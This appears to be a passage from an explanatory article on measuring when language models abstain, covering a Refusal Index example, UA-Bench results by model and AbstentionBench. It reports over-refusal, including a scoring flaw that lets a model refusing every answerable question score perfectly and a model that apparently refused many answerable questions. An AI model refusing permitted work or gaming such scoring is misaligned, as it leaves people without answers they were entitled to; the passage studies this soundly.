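At the start of the invented log, the system refuses 60 questions in a hundred, 42 of which it would get wrong, and answers 40, 6 of them wrongly. That gives ρ ≈ 0.77 and an index of about 0.75. After round 3 it refuses 8, of which it would get 7 wrong, and answers 92, 46 of them wrongly, so the index falls to about 0.49. The fall correctly shows that the system's refusals track its errors less closely. But 0.49 is an ordinary value, close to the average of 0.48 that Pan and colleagues found for five models on questions drawn from Wikipedia. The index doesn't reveal that half of the answers shown are wrong, so it has to be read alongside selective risk.

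The index's advantage is that it stays fairly stable when a model becomes more or less willing to refuse. When the researchers used four prompts to change that willingness in five models, the index varied by about 9% of its average value, compared with 19% to 47% for five other measures. Across 16 models from 2024 and 2025, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index. Model family mattered more, and Claude models scored highest. This suggests that training methods affect how well a model chooses which questions to refuse more than its knowledge does.

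A model that abstains on the right questions when they come alone doesn't always do so when they come with documents. For the same five models, the average index dropped from 0.48 to 0.32 on a set that included documents without the answer, and to 0.24 on a set that included documents contradicting each other. A developer who plans to connect the model to a search tool should therefore measure the index with search results in the prompt.

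The Refusal Index doesn't measure why a model refused. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly with UA-Bench, a set of more than 3,500 questions drawn from six datasets. The model must answer, say that the question is ambiguous or lacks information, or say that the question is clear but beyond its ability. The reason matters because a model should ask for clarification when the question is ambiguous and search when it lacks the knowledge. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

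| Model | Knowledge: flawed question | Knowledge: beyond the model | Reasoning: flawed question | Reasoning: beyond the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

On knowledge questions, all five were better at identifying flawed questions than at recognizing gaps in their own knowledge. In the last two rows, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solved about as many mathematics problems as the ordinary version, but it never correctly identified a problem as beyond its ability. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning training leads a model to expect that a solution exists, so it attributes its failures to the question. However, the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B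 was better than the ordinary one at recognizing gaps in its knowledge.

The benchmark's scoring can reward unnecessary refusals, which is a problem for abstention training. When a model refuses an answerable question, the benchmark counts the question as unsolved and then gives the model credit for saying that the question was beyond it. A model that refused every answerable question this way could get a perfect score for recognizing its limits. GPT-5 mini answered only 2.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, probably because it refused many of them. The F1 score doesn't show how many of those refusals were unnecessary, but a pass in which the model has to answer every question would.

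Ren and colleagues also offer some evidence that training can carry over from one kind of question to another. They used reinforcement learning to teach two Qwen3 models to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, training only on rewritten mathematics problems. The models improved on knowledge questions as well, without losing accuracy.

AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests a wider range of questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, including ones with false premises, outdated information or unclear intent. They too found that training models to reason tended to make them worse at abstaining. The right response depends on the question rather than on what the model knows, so a developer can reuse the labels every round, even as the model changes. The set needs to be paired with answerable questions in the same style to catch over-refusal.
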